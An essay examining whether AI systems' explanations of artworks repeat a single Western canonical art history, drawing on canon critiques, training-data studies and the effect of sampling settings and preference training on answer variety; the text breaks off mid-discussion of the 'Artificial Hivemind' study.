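# Whether AI art explanations repeat one canonical art history

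## The art-historical canon and the question about AI

The art-historical canon is the set of artists and works that textbooks, museums and university courses treat as the most important. Almost everyone would include Michelangelo, Rembrandt and Picasso. A canonical narrative arranges these artists and works into a story. The best-known one starts in Greece, resumes in Renaissance Italy and runs through Europe to the modernism of Paris and New York. Museums, schools and people at home now ask AI models to explain artworks, and those models were trained on enormous collections of text that include a good deal of art history. Do their explanations repeat that one story, whatever picture the user shows them?

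Art historians have argued for more than fifty years about whether their own books repeat one canonical art history. They disagree about what the fault is, so anyone testing an AI model has to decide which fault to look for.

### From Vasari to the survey books

The word "canon" comes from the Greek *kanon*, a rule or standard, and early on it meant the officially accepted list of writings that make up scripture. *Differencing the Canon* (Pollock, 1999) traces how it came to mean the works that academies and universities rank as the best and expect every beginner to study. Pollock adds that there has never been only one canon, and that what belongs in it changes. For example, eighteenth-century critics dismissed Rembrandt as a sloppy painter of low subjects, but nineteenth-century admirers looked at the same pictures and saw a great religious artist.

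The story told by art history has changed less than the list of artists in it. In *Modern Global Art and Its Discontents*, Mitter finds the outline of later art history already present in the *Lives* of the artists, which the Italian painter Giorgio Vasari published in 1550. For Vasari, art progresses toward the convincing representation of the visible world, and Florence, Rome and Venice innovate while the rest of Italy learns late and imitates. In the eighteenth century, the German antiquarian Johann Joachim Winckelmann praised the "noble simplicity and quiet grandeur" of classical art and treated differences of climate, nation and race in art as objective facts. Hegel gave artistic progress a philosophical basis by describing it as the unfolding of a world spirit. Later writers influenced by Darwin extended the scale of progress to the whole world, with "primitive" art at the bottom, Victorian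 history painting at the top and Indian miniatures at a "respectable middle rank".

Mitter covers four centuries briefly and takes much of the account from other historians, but the continuity is real in places. In *On the Formation of Canons*, Ginsburgh and Weyers studied the late-twentieth-century canons of the Italian Renaissance and Flemish realism. They traced most of the artists back some 400 years, to the second edition of Vasari's *Lives* or to the *Schilder-boeck* of his northern counterpart, Karel van Mander.

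Most students learn the canonical story of art from a one-volume survey that runs from prehistory to the present. According to Elkins's *Art History as a Global Discipline* (2006), E. H. Gombrich's *The Story of Art* was the best-selling survey of the second half of the twentieth century, followed by Helen Gardner's, with H. W. Janson's *History of Art* a distant third. The first edition of Janson's book, published in 1962, included no women and dealt mostly with Europe. When a much-changed edition appeared in 2006, an art historian told the *New York Times* that there was no longer a general belief in a single canon, according to History News Network.

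That may be what art historians believe. What they write about is another matter. Elkins obtained a printout of two decades of entries from a major database, the *Bibliography of the History of Art*, and counted citations by artist. Picasso came first with 757, then Dürer with 616 and Rubens with 600, down to Palladio in tenth place with 377. The top hundred were all European or North American and nearly all men. At the other end, about 10,000 artists appeared once each. Add up the top ten and they have 5,124 citations, roughly half as many as those ten thousand people put together. The survey books grew in a similar way: their authors added women, artists of colour and postcolonial artists without really displacing anyone. (The printout dates from 1999, and a count of publications can't tell anyone what the publications argue.)

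### What the critics object to

In *Why Have There Been No Great Women Artists?*, Nochlin (1971) rejected the two answers feminists were most inclined to give. The first was to rediscover forgotten women and argue for their merit. She thought this well worth doing, but it does not answer the question and can even reinforce the implication that women are incapable of greatness, since many of the rediscovered artists had modest careers. The second was to claim a separate, feminine kind of greatness. Nochlin found no style common to Artemisia Gentileschi, Rosa Bonheur and Georgia O'Keeffe; each seemed closer to the artists of her own period than to other women.

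Nochlin's own answer was that institutions had held women back. From the Renaissance until late in the nineteenth century, painters needed long study of the nude model to attempt history painting, the most prestigious category, and the academies barred women from that study. The official academy in London still did not admit women to life drawing in 1893, and when it later did, the model had to be "partially draped". Nochlin also compares women with aristocrats, who had plenty of education and leisure but likewise produced almost no major artists. Few people would attribute that to an inborn lack of genius.

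More than half a century later, Spies-Gans (2025), in *The Spirit of a Particular Age*, was still asking why people treat women artists as rare, exciting discoveries when art historians have long known about them. Pollock offers an explanation of sorts. Nochlin had kept the usual meaning of greatness when she granted that no woman equals Michelangelo or Rembrandt, but Pollock questions the standard of greatness itself. She calls the canon a "discursive formation", roughly a way of talking that makes certain objects count as products of mastery, ties mastery to white men and presents the result as simply a matter of quality. On this view, Mary Cassatt, Frida Kahlo and O'Keeffe are famous but not canonical, because nobody measures other artists against them. Adding more women's names would not change that standard, and separate fields for women's art or Black art risk repeating the segregation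 they set out to end. Pollock instead proposes rereading art history as a whole, Van Gogh and Toulouse-Lautrec as well as Gentileschi, for what the accepted readings have obscured.

Some of Pollock's argument is very hard to test, especially the psychoanalytic part about the pleasure scholars take in their heroes. Her remark about benchmarks is easier to test, by counting how often explanations of Cassatt mention Degas and how often explanations of Degas mention Cassatt. A large gap would show at least the visible part of what Pollock describes, and the same count works for a chatbot's answers and for a textbook.

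Elkins asks whether art history is one discipline worldwide or several that share a name, and gives five arguments each way. As evidence for several, he notes that newspaper criticism served as art history in Paraguay when he visited in 2002, and that a 1960 Turkish survey by Burhan Toprak stops covering European art at a fifteenth-century altarpiece and ends with Hindu art and Japan. He finds the case for a single discipline stronger. In 2000 he discovered that art academies in Beijing, Hangzhou and Nanjing were teaching formal analysis, division into periods and iconography (the study of subjects and symbols) from translated European authors, and applying them to both Chinese and non-Chinese art. India and China have their own old traditions of writing about art, but Elkins says no art historian who wrote that way today could get a permanent university post. He later wrote in *North Atlantic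 Art History and Its Alternatives* that the subjects of art history are becoming more diverse while the writing becomes more uniform.

Ray and Gupta (2007), in *Is Art History Global?*, replied that this makes "non-Western" scholars' work derivative if they use Western methods and not history if they use older local ones. ("Non-Western" here means everywhere outside Europe and its settler societies, not a single tradition.) Ray and Gupta's counterexample is Rajendralal Mitra's *The Antiquities of Orissa* (1875). Mitra adopted the scientific drawings and the manner of British surveys of Indian architecture, then used them to argue against the British verdict. He saw grandeur in ornament that the colonial antiquarian James Fergusson had considered decadent.

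This seems right, and it complicates any test of AI. If the same method can support opposite narratives, then finding that a model always uses formal analysis does not by itself show that it always tells the canonical one.

Mitter objects that art historians judge Western and colonial artists differently for borrowing. Picasso borrowed from African sculpture, and a 1984 exhibition in New York presented the resemblance as an "affinity" that did not diminish him as an artist. The Indian painter Gaganendranath Tagore adapted Cubism for a series of small, poetic pictures between 1921 and 1928. In 1959 the English art historian W. G. Archer judged them weak and, worse, "un-Indian". Mitter calls this the "Picasso manqué syndrome", *manqué* meaning someone who tried to be something and fell short. Good imitation by a colonial artist is dismissed as aping and bad imitation as a failure to learn,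 so no picture Tagore painted in that style could have been accepted.

Mitter prefers to ask what an artist was using a style for. In *Collapsing Certainties*, published in The Cairo Review, he asks this about Jamini Roy (1887–1972), who developed a radically simplified style from the village scroll painting of Bengal. Mitter views Roy's paintings in the context of British rule in India, as an argument for the village community against the colonial city, so he doesn't treat it as a defect that they came later than comparable art in Paris.

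A single critic from 1959 is thin evidence about a whole discipline, though there is other support. Elkins, in *Writing About Modernist Painting Outside Western Europe and North America*, observes that *Art Since 1900*, which he considers the best text on modernist painting, contains virtually no works from outside those two regions. He is gloomier than Mitter about the remedy. Modernism prizes whoever did a thing first, so work that comes later elsewhere looks slightly lesser by the logic of the subject, and Elkins doubts that any critical approach to modernist painting is free of that logic. (Defenders of the canon such as Harold Bloom would say that quality did the sorting.)

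### Description and interpretation

The same essay by Elkins has an example that separates description from interpretation, two things an explanation does. Albert Namatjira (1902–1959) was an Aboriginal artist who learned watercolour from a white Australian painter, Rex Battarbee, and painted the country around Alice Springs. A description states what anyone can see in a work or how somebody made it. Namatjira's paintings can be described as watercolour landscapes in stark light, with emphasis scattered across the scene, a lot going on near the edges and a distinct texture for each area. An interpretation, or reading, states what the work means, why the artist made it or why it matters.

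The critics disagree about that, though they could all agree about what is on the paper. Some in the 1950s took the pictures as Western art and as proof of what Aboriginal people could achieve once "civilized". Others held that a "tribal way of thinking" had shaped every brush stroke. Still others valued the pictures as an uncannily faithful record of the land. In 1992 Ian Burn and Ann Stephen argued that the scattered emphasis and busy edges were themselves the Aboriginal element. Elkins isn't convinced, because asymmetry and attention to texture had been common in English landscape watercolour since Cotman in the early nineteenth century.

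Description and interpretation overlap somewhat. Calling a composition "unbalanced", for example, assumes a balance that the painter may never have wanted. But a reader can check most of a description against the picture, which isn't possible with an interpretation.

Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, argue that the way visitors interpret art in museums is learned rather than innate, and that art history and criticism developed it over time. The visitor reads the placard, which places the work in a lineage of artists, and then looks for something timeless behind the work. A system that writes like a placard will probably supply a lineage too, so the choice of lineage matters a lot.

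### How a model turns a picture into an explanation

Most of these systems are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text. In a common design, one part of the model cuts the picture into small squares and converts each into a long list of numbers. Because this part was trained on very many captioned pictures, the numbers carry information about what the picture probably shows, as well as its colours and outlines. A connecting layer converts them into the format that the language part uses for words, and the language part receives them along with the user's question. It then calculates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. What the answer says about Florence or Cubism comes from patterns the model learned in training, unless someone supplies a text to work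 from. Some AI museum guides, for example, first fetch passages from the museum's own writing. Developers also put the model through post-training, a later stage in which it learns to give the kind of answer that people or graders prefer.

So the picture constrains the description much more tightly than the interpretation. The pixels of a Namatjira painting show where the trees are, but the model can judge whether Battarbee's lessons matter only from the text it was trained on or given. Because word choice usually involves some chance, two answers to the same question can differ in every sentence and still give the same interpretation.

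### Four claims to test separately

The charge that AI explanations repeat one canonical art history can mean at least four things:

- Coverage: the systems mention some traditions less than others, or leave them out.
- Quality: when the systems do explain works from those traditions, they make more mistakes or have less to offer.
- Framework: the systems explain all works in the same terms, for instance by their place on the road to European modernism.
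- Variety: the answers about any one work differ too little from each other, across repeated attempts, users or systems. A fall in variety of this kind is homogenisation.

Coverage, quality, framework and variety each need different evidence. Measuring coverage requires counting, and judging quality requires specialists who can mark the answers. To identify the framework, someone has to sort the readings by what they assume, and measuring variety requires many answers about the same work. The four may well be correlated in practice, but they don't have to be.

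Suppose a student asks a chatbot for fifty paintings that everyone should know, and forty-five of them are European. If the student then shows it a Song-dynasty landscape, the chatbot explains the painting correctly, in terms that Chinese critics of painting used, and offers several readings of it. Its only fault is its coverage. Survey courses can have the same problem. Smarthistory, an art-history teaching site, describes courses that cover whole regions with a handful of objects because Michelangelo can't be cut. A teacher of such a course may know plenty about those regions.

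Suppose a museum app has a hundred entries on Italian sculpture and a hundred on Yoruba carving. The Italian entries are accurate, but many of the Yoruba ones name the wrong deity or century, even though the app's creators took care to use Yoruba ideas. The app's answers vary a good deal, but some differ because they are wrong in different ways. The two traditions have equal coverage, and adding Yoruba entries of the same quality would add more errors.

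Explanations of Gaganendranath Tagore's work illustrate how a framework can be repeated even when the conclusions differ. A chatbot could give his dates correctly and mention his Cubist pictures of the 1920s, yet tell one user that he mastered Picasso's language and another that he never quite grasped it. These answers contradict each other without any factual mistake or gap in coverage, but both measure him by his distance from Paris, which is Mitter's syndrome. If Elkins is right that art history's subjects are becoming more diverse while its writing becomes more uniform, human scholarship is already close to doing the same.

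Finally, a system could explain Namatjira's paintings through the way his own people, the Arrernte, understand the land he painted, a Raphael altarpiece through the Mass, and a Mughal miniature through the court that ordered it. Its explanations would be accurate and would not hold the works to a common standard. But it could still give every visitor the same reading of Namatjira and leave out the dispute about him. Whether that is a fault depends on whether his watercolours have more than one correct reading.

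## How training material favours some artists and traditions

A model can only interpret Namatjira's work if its training material contained an interpretation, or something close enough to build one from. The text includes web pages, encyclopedias and digitised books, and the captioned pictures come mostly from websites, including those of museums. Companies rarely publish exactly what they used, so researchers count what is in open datasets, which many developers have used and which probably resemble the private ones.

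### Pictures, records and texts

In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match places named in image captions to countries. The captions came from three large open datasets and covered 20 everyday things, such as houses and flags. In English captions, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada made up 48.0% of the samples, all of Africa 3.8% and South America 1.8%. Countries with a higher GDP tended to have more captions (a correlation of 0.82). These figures don't measure shares of art, because the study looked at everyday things and left out captions that name no place, but captions of paintings come from the same general supply.

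WikiArt, a website to which volunteers upload pictures, is a standard art collection in AI research. *Have Large Vision-Language Models Mastered Art History?* (Strafforello, Soydaner and colleagues, 2024) counts 81,449 paintings by 1,119 artists, from the fifteenth century to the present. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) counts almost as many pictures but only 128 named artists, mostly Western and from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. The lower count probably comes from a version that names only the most frequent artists and labels the rest "unknown". By the 2026 paper's figures, Impressionism, Realism and Romanticism account for 38% of the pictures, and Picasso has 762, nearly 1%.

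WikiArt's selection partly reflects the canon, but it also depends on what volunteers could find. *The Shape of Art History in the Eyes of the Machine* (2018) notes that the collection is weighted heavily toward the twentieth century, especially after the Second World War, and lacks some works that art historians consider important. *Biases in Generative Art* (2020) gives both availability and the preferences of dataset curators as reasons why art datasets contain mostly European artists.

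Museum records are broader. Taylor and colleagues also analysed 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. These are some of the departments, with the number of images that scored at least 6 on an automatic filter:

| Department | Images | Scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 435 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 1,240 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 7 |
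| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 15 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 |
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 483 |

A single department covers Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and it has 2.5% of the museum's images. European Paintings has even fewer, although European painting is not neglected. Image counts don't measure how much people have written about each work. The museum may have one photograph each of a Rembrandt and a Greek cup, but people have written vastly more about the Rembrandt.

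The filter in the last column is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which developers have used to pick attractive training pictures for image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Its scores don't consistently follow the canon. Greek and Roman art, where the canonical narrative starts, does almost as badly as African art. In WikiArt, 208 of the 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, a painter of French city views, scored at least 6.5, compared with only one of Picasso's 762. Taylor and colleagues traced the ratings behind the filter mainly to English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. The filter favours realistic landscapes, cities and portraits, which reflects a Western taste but not that of art historians. Because it selects pictures for image generators, it has little direct bearing on what a chatbot writes.

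*Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* (Singh, Bhatia and Joshi, 2026) examines gender in a sample of 1,500 objects from the same museum. Men made 71% of the 882 works for which the researchers could infer the artist's gender. They relied largely on first names, which may explain the doubtful finding that women made 24% of the fifteenth-century works. Andrea, for example, is a man's name in Italian but usually a woman's name in English. The paper also cites a survey of major American museums in which over 85% of the artists were men. The researchers then checked whether CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, matched men's works more strongly with words like "masterpiece". They found no significant difference, but they consider the score too crude to prove that the model is fair.

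Text about individual works is much scarcer than pictures of them. *ArtSeek* (Fanelli, Vessio and Castellano, 2025) used a database of 116,475 artworks from WikiArt. Only 13,626 of these, about 12%, had a link to Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and fewer still had a Wikipedia article. WikiArt itself has no original interpretations of the works, according to *The ArtBench Dataset* (2022). What a model writes about the meaning of most of these pictures must therefore come from other sources or from texts about other pictures. Digitised books are one such source, and they probably favour older art history, such as Vasari and Winckelmann, because its copyright has expired. Pollock's book is still in copyright, although AI companies have trained on copyrighted books too.

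### From frequency to recall

During training, the language part of a model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word more likely. Each time "The Starry Night" occurs near "Van Gogh" or "asylum", the adjustment strengthens the link between them. A famous painting turns up thousands of times, in biographies, school essays, auction news and adverts for mugs. The model therefore forms many associations with it, which many differently worded questions can bring out. A painting described on only three web pages produces few adjustments, and later training can undo them.

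Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that the strongest models they tested had stored most rare facts but had more trouble recalling them. They tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to that fact and had it supply the rest. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked ordinary questions without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions (roughly, "who made this?" and "what did this person make?").

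Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-visited fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the unpopular ones. Reasoning before answering narrowed this gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

GPT-5 also recalled more stored facts when the question followed the same direction as the original text (82.9%) than when it reversed it (74%). A model could therefore correctly name the painter of an obscure picture but never mention the picture when asked what that painter made. This is one way a chatbot could explain a Song landscape well but still fill a list of fifty great paintings with forty-five European ones.

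All of these facts came from Wikipedia, so the result doesn't cover traditions that Wikipedia barely describes. Fanelli and colleagues had three people rate a model's descriptions of 14 paintings. The descriptions were much worse for four paintings from a gallery in Bitonto, in southern Italy, that have no Wikipedia article. Four paintings is a tiny sample, but it suggests that obscure works get worse descriptions within Europe too.

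Something similar seems to happen with pictures. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) tested models by showing them a painting and asking which of four others was in the same style, meaning by the same painter. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL 8B was right 73.0% of the time for painters it could name and 37.2% for painters it couldn't, where guessing would give 25%. Having a name for a style may make it easier to compare, or the painters the model can name may just have more distinctive styles. It is hard to tell which, because comparisons of the model's internal numbers, which involve no written answer, also worked better for the painters it could name.

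*Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art* (2025) found that an artist's popularity did not seem to help models recognise their paintings. Van Gogh and Dalí were among the ten worst-recognised painters, and no model accepted the *Mona Lisa* as authentic. People constantly copy and parody famous pictures, which may explain some of this, since a model trained on thousands of fake *Mona Lisas* may be more likely to classify the original as fake.

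Strafforello and colleagues tested how well models label artistic styles. The models scored best on Baroque, Impressionism, Romanticism and *ukiyo-e*, the Japanese tradition of woodblock prints and paintings. Strafforello and colleagues connect the differences in scores to how long each style lasted and how many works it produced. About 16% of WikiArt is Impressionist, by Taylor and colleagues' count, and one model, LLaVA, gave that label to 15.93% of the pictures. Strafforello and colleagues attribute LLaVA's figure to the style's popularity, but it hardly used the label too often. The good scores for *ukiyo-e* show that models can label a non-Western tradition well if it is famous enough abroad.

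### What fills the gap

A model still produces an answer when it has little to recall about a work. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) traced where such answers come from, using food and clothing. The researchers used OLMo-7B, a small language model whose training text anyone can search. They had it complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", 300 times for each of 110 cultures. Then they searched the training text for each food or garment and checked whether it appeared with that culture distinctly more often than with the others.

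The more documents mentioned a culture, the more foods and garments the model had specifically learned for it (correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing). It had learned no specific garments for 65 of the 110 cultures. It mostly filled the gap with generic items like "t-shirt", but sometimes used items from a more frequently mentioned culture, such as a kimono for a Korean neighbour.

An art explanation could go wrong in the same two ways, with a sentence about "vibrant colours" and "deep spiritual meaning" in place of the t-shirt, or a comparison with Cubism in place of the kimono. This is only an analogy, and OLMo-7B is far weaker than current models. But *Pothen* (Jiang, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) found the same borrowing when models identified museum objects. It showed nine models photographs of 750 objects and asked for each one's title, culture, period, place of origin and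 maker. One model identified a butter dish made in the United States by the Union Porcelain Works in 1885 as European, another as Japanese and a third as Chinese. An American celery vase was identified as Dutch, from a workshop in Delft. The models seem to have judged these objects by what they resembled.

Both objects were Western, so this result counts against the expectation that models do best on Western art. The nine models got all five details right for only 2% to 8% of objects. Eight did best on East Asia, and five did worst on Europe. Museums may record no maker for many East Asian objects, in which case "unknown" counts as a correct answer. The comparison also left out East Asian sculpture and included no African region, and most of the models were small or inexpensive. Still, if the amount of Western training material alone determined accuracy, Europe should not come last so often.

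### Missing works, missing texts and outsiders' texts

A tradition can be "underrepresented" in training data in several ways. Its works may be missing because nobody has photographed them or put the photographs online. The photographs may be available, but not writing in the tradition's own language. Or there may be plenty of writing, but nearly all of it by outsiders. Adding more photographs helps only with the first problem.

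Caption language greatly affects what a dataset contains. When Basu and colleagues switched from English to Spanish captions, South America's share rose from 1.8% to 26.4%. A developer who keeps only English captions therefore discards a lot of South American material that is already on the web.

The closest evidence for art criticism concerns Chinese painting. *HanMoVLM* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could grade paintings from 0 to 5 by the criteria of Chinese critics: brush and ink, "spirit resonance" (roughly, the life in a painting) and "artistic conception" (the mood or world it evokes). GPT-5.1 gave the right grade 17.7% of the time, about the same as guessing at random among the six grades, and Gemini 3 Pro did so 33.8% of the time. Qwen3-VL 8B, a much smaller model, started at 18.5%. Telling it to follow the experts' procedure raised its accuracy only to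 21.5%, but training it on about 13,000 paintings with expert-checked explanations raised it to 46.7%.

Worked examples helped far more than naming the criteria, which had little effect. This would be expected if general training data contain too few such examples. However, the grades are questionable because those for real paintings come from auction prices, and every image graded below 3 is AI-generated. The trained model may have learned mainly to recognise AI-generated images and expensive paintings, rather than to judge spirit resonance.

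More text about an artist can do harm when outsiders wrote it. If most of a model's training text on Gaganendranath Tagore repeats Archer's dismissal of his Cubism, adding similar text makes the model more likely to repeat that verdict. But English-language texts aren't always by outsiders. Rajendralal Mitra defended the architecture of Orissa in English, so an English-only dataset could include him. A photograph of the temples with a caption from Fergusson, however, would add the colonial judgement along with the work.

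### The study of African art in AI datasets

Bignotti's *Potential bias in AI* makes the most direct case about African art, arguing that there is too little data on it and that the existing data are poor, because museums and scholars long treated it as a separate, "primitive" category. Bignotti cites an estimate that about two-thirds of web content is in English, and argues that Africans end up consuming other people's information about their own culture. Bignotti adds that language models often give generic answers about African heritage, as if to make up for past neglect.

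Bignotti's study is theoretical and doesn't count the contents of any dataset. Bignotti cites other authors for the claim that language models have trained on a mostly Western canon. A preliminary test adapts the Bias Intelligence Quotient, a score that combines an answer's signs of bias, emotional tone and sensitivity to context with the diversity of the training data. Bignotti tried it on a few questions about African art, its relation to Western art and colonialism. The results agreed with those of the people who devised the score, but Bignotti gives no figures and says the results can't be generalised.

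Bignotti's method is also flawed because it assigns the diversity of the training data a fixed penalty in advance instead of measuring it. The scores therefore can't show that undiverse data caused the biased answers. Oddly, the penalty is higher for Latimer AI (0.3) than for ChatGPT (0.2), even though Latimer's developers deliberately included minority histories and oral traditions. Bignotti may well be right about African art, but the test provides almost no evidence for the claim.

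### Whether models have also absorbed the critics

One could object that the skew hardly matters, because a model has trained on far more art history than fits on a wall label of perhaps a hundred words. Fanelli and colleagues extracted 8.2 million passages on the visual arts from English Wikipedia alone. Material on that scale almost certainly includes Nochlin's argument about the academies and much of Pollock's and Mitter's work, at least in summary. The default reading might then discuss patronage, empire and the exclusion of women, as a recent exhibition catalogue would, and sound nothing like Janson in 1962.

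The first half of this argument is well supported. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested. *Artwork Interpretation with Vision Language Models* (2025), a study of three models and 38 images, reports that the models had substantial art-historical knowledge but failed when an artist broke with convention or used it ambiguously.

Whether a model will bring up a criticism it has stored is much less certain. Calderon and colleagues found that recall gets harder the more a question differs from the setting in which the model learned the fact. They studied facts rather than interpretations, but the same could easily happen with criticism of the canon, much of which appears in essays about the canon. If a user uploads a painting by Rosa Bonheur and asks "What is this?", the request is much closer to a caption than to such an essay, and the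 answer may mention only horses, realism and a date.

Critics have also written more about some artworks than others. Writers have linked Gauguin's Tahitian paintings to colonialism so often that a model could hardly avoid learning the connection, but there may be no critical essay about a little-known painter outside the canon. Critics even add to the fame of the artists they criticise. Pollock reinterprets Van Gogh, and every account of Mitter's "Picasso manqué syndrome" puts Tagore's name next to Picasso's again. A model could therefore repeat criticisms of the canon accurately and still draw most of its associations from canonical art.

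Models probably use recent academic language for famous and much-debated works, but they are less likely to use it evenly across all works. Post-training could push them either way. A fairly simple test would be to show a model several hundred works with a neutral question, count how often it mentions topics like colonial collecting or academies that barred some artists, and then ask about those topics directly. If it explains them well only when asked, the model has learned the criticism but omits it by default.

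## Why a model tends to repeat one interpretation

A model can learn both Archer's dismissal of Gaganendranath Tagore and Mitter's defence of him, and still give every user the same one. Training on several interpretations makes several answers possible, but how often each appears depends on how the program uses the model's probabilities to choose words and on what the developers rewarded in post-training.

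### How the program settles on an answer

Suppose a model fresh from its first training gets the same Namatjira watercolour many times, with the question "What is this painting about?" In 60% of its answers the picture is a landscape in the European tradition, in 30% it is a faithful record of his country, and in 10% its composition is distinctively Aboriginal. (The percentages are invented, and the three readings simplify the real dispute.)

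A model writes its answer word by word, and its interpretation follows from the words it picks. Once an answer opens with "Working in the European watercolour tradition", its interpretation is nearly settled, because the later words have to fit the earlier ones. A model that reasons before it answers can compare interpretations first, but the early words of that reasoning also constrain the later ones.

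A setting called temperature controls how random each word choice is. The program raises every probability to the power of 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling. If the choice among the three readings came down to a single word, a temperature of 0.5 would turn 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At a temperature of 0, the program always takes the most likely word, so it would always choose the European landscape. Another common setting, top-p, excludes unlikely words. With top-p at 0.9, the program keeps only the most likely words needed to reach a total probability of 90%, which would remove the third reading in this example.

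Researchers often set the temperature to 0 to make their results repeatable. In *Seeing Differently* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored 1,069 European paintings on twelve traits at temperature 0, once as a formalist critic, once as a social-historical critic and once as an iconographic critic. That setting is sensible for comparing the three critics, but it can't show how much one critic's answers would vary.

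The effective number of readings measures variety as a single number. It is exp(H), where H is the entropy, the negative sum of each reading's probability times the natural logarithm of that probability. Three equally common readings give 3, and one reading that always appears gives 1. The invented Namatjira answers give about 2.5.

### What preference training does to the probabilities

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example questions and answers. Preference training often comes next. In its classic form, people compare or score answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and training then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Unchecked, this could produce strange answers that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from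 the score based on how far the language model has drifted from its version before preference training.

The aim is to make the average reward, minus β times the drift, as large as possible. Drift here means the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best solution. At the optimum, reward − β × ln(new probability / old probability) has to be the same for every answer, since otherwise moving some probability from one answer to another would improve the total. Rearranging gives the standard formula:

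**new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)**

- The old probability is how likely the model was to give a certain answer before preference training, and the new probability is how likely it is afterwards.
- The reward is the score the reward model gives that answer.
- β (beta) is the price of drift, a positive number that the developers choose.
- exp(...) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets.
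- ∝ means "proportional to": after multiplying, divide each result by the total so that they add up to 1.

Say the three readings of the watercolour earn rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and β is 0.5. Dividing the rewards by β gives 2, 1 and 0, so the old probabilities get multiplied by 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The products are 4.43, 0.82 and 0.10. Divided by their total, 5.35, they become about 0.83, 0.15 and 0.02. The effective number of readings has fallen from 2.5 to 1.7. Other values of β give other results:

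| | European landscape | Record of his country | Aboriginal composition | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| β = 5 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 2.4 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 1.7 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.003 | almost 0 | 1.0 |
| Always the likeliest answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As β shrinks toward zero, the probability piles up on the highest-scoring answers among those the old model could already give, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) locates the pressure toward one answer in the maximising of reward itself, with the penalty merely pushing back. (Real training only approximates the formula, and some developers leave the penalty out.)

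The formula can also preserve or increase variety. If all three readings earned the same reward, their probabilities would stay the same. If the rewards were reversed, to 0, 0.5 and 1, the probabilities would become 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, and the effective number would rise to almost 3. The effect on variety therefore depends largely on whether raters prefer the answers that were already common.

### Raters and familiar text

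People seem to prefer answers with more predictable wording, at least a little. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers to general questions separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with equal correctness ratings, using two models without post-training to calculate how probable each answer's wording was. The answers with more probable wording tended to get higher helpfulness ratings.

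Zhang and colleagues describe this with a reward equal to true merit plus α × ln(old probability) plus noise. If α were 0, familiarity would make no difference. They estimated α at 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with the other.

Putting that reward into the formula raises the old probability to the power of 1 + α/β. Suppose raters consider the three Namatjira readings equally good, and α and β are both 0.5. The power is then 2, and squaring and rescaling the probabilities gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, the same as a temperature of 0.5. A mild preference for familiar wording has raised the most common reading from 60% to 78%, with no new evidence about the painting.

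In the HelpSteer test, two equally correct answers may still differ in clarity. Clear writing is more predictable than muddled writing, so part of α may reflect a good preference for clarity. The test also measures the effect of wording, so an unusual reading in plain English might be penalised very little, though a reading that needs a term like "spirit resonance" would probably be penalised more than one about "vibrant colours".

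The reward models can add arbitrary preferences. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended questions, with 25 people judging each item. People often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Reward models matched the average human score less well when people disagreed or thought the answers were about equally good. This is likely to be true of two respectable readings of a painting, so a reward model might rank one above the other for no good reason, and training would then make that reading the default.

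### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its critics

The same study is the best-known evidence that models repeat themselves and each other. It won a best paper award at the NeurIPS conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026). Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that users had asked a chatbot in English, and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. They report 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each question 50 times, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. A separate program converted every answer into a list of numbers so that the researchers could calculate how similar any two answers were, with 1 as the maximum.

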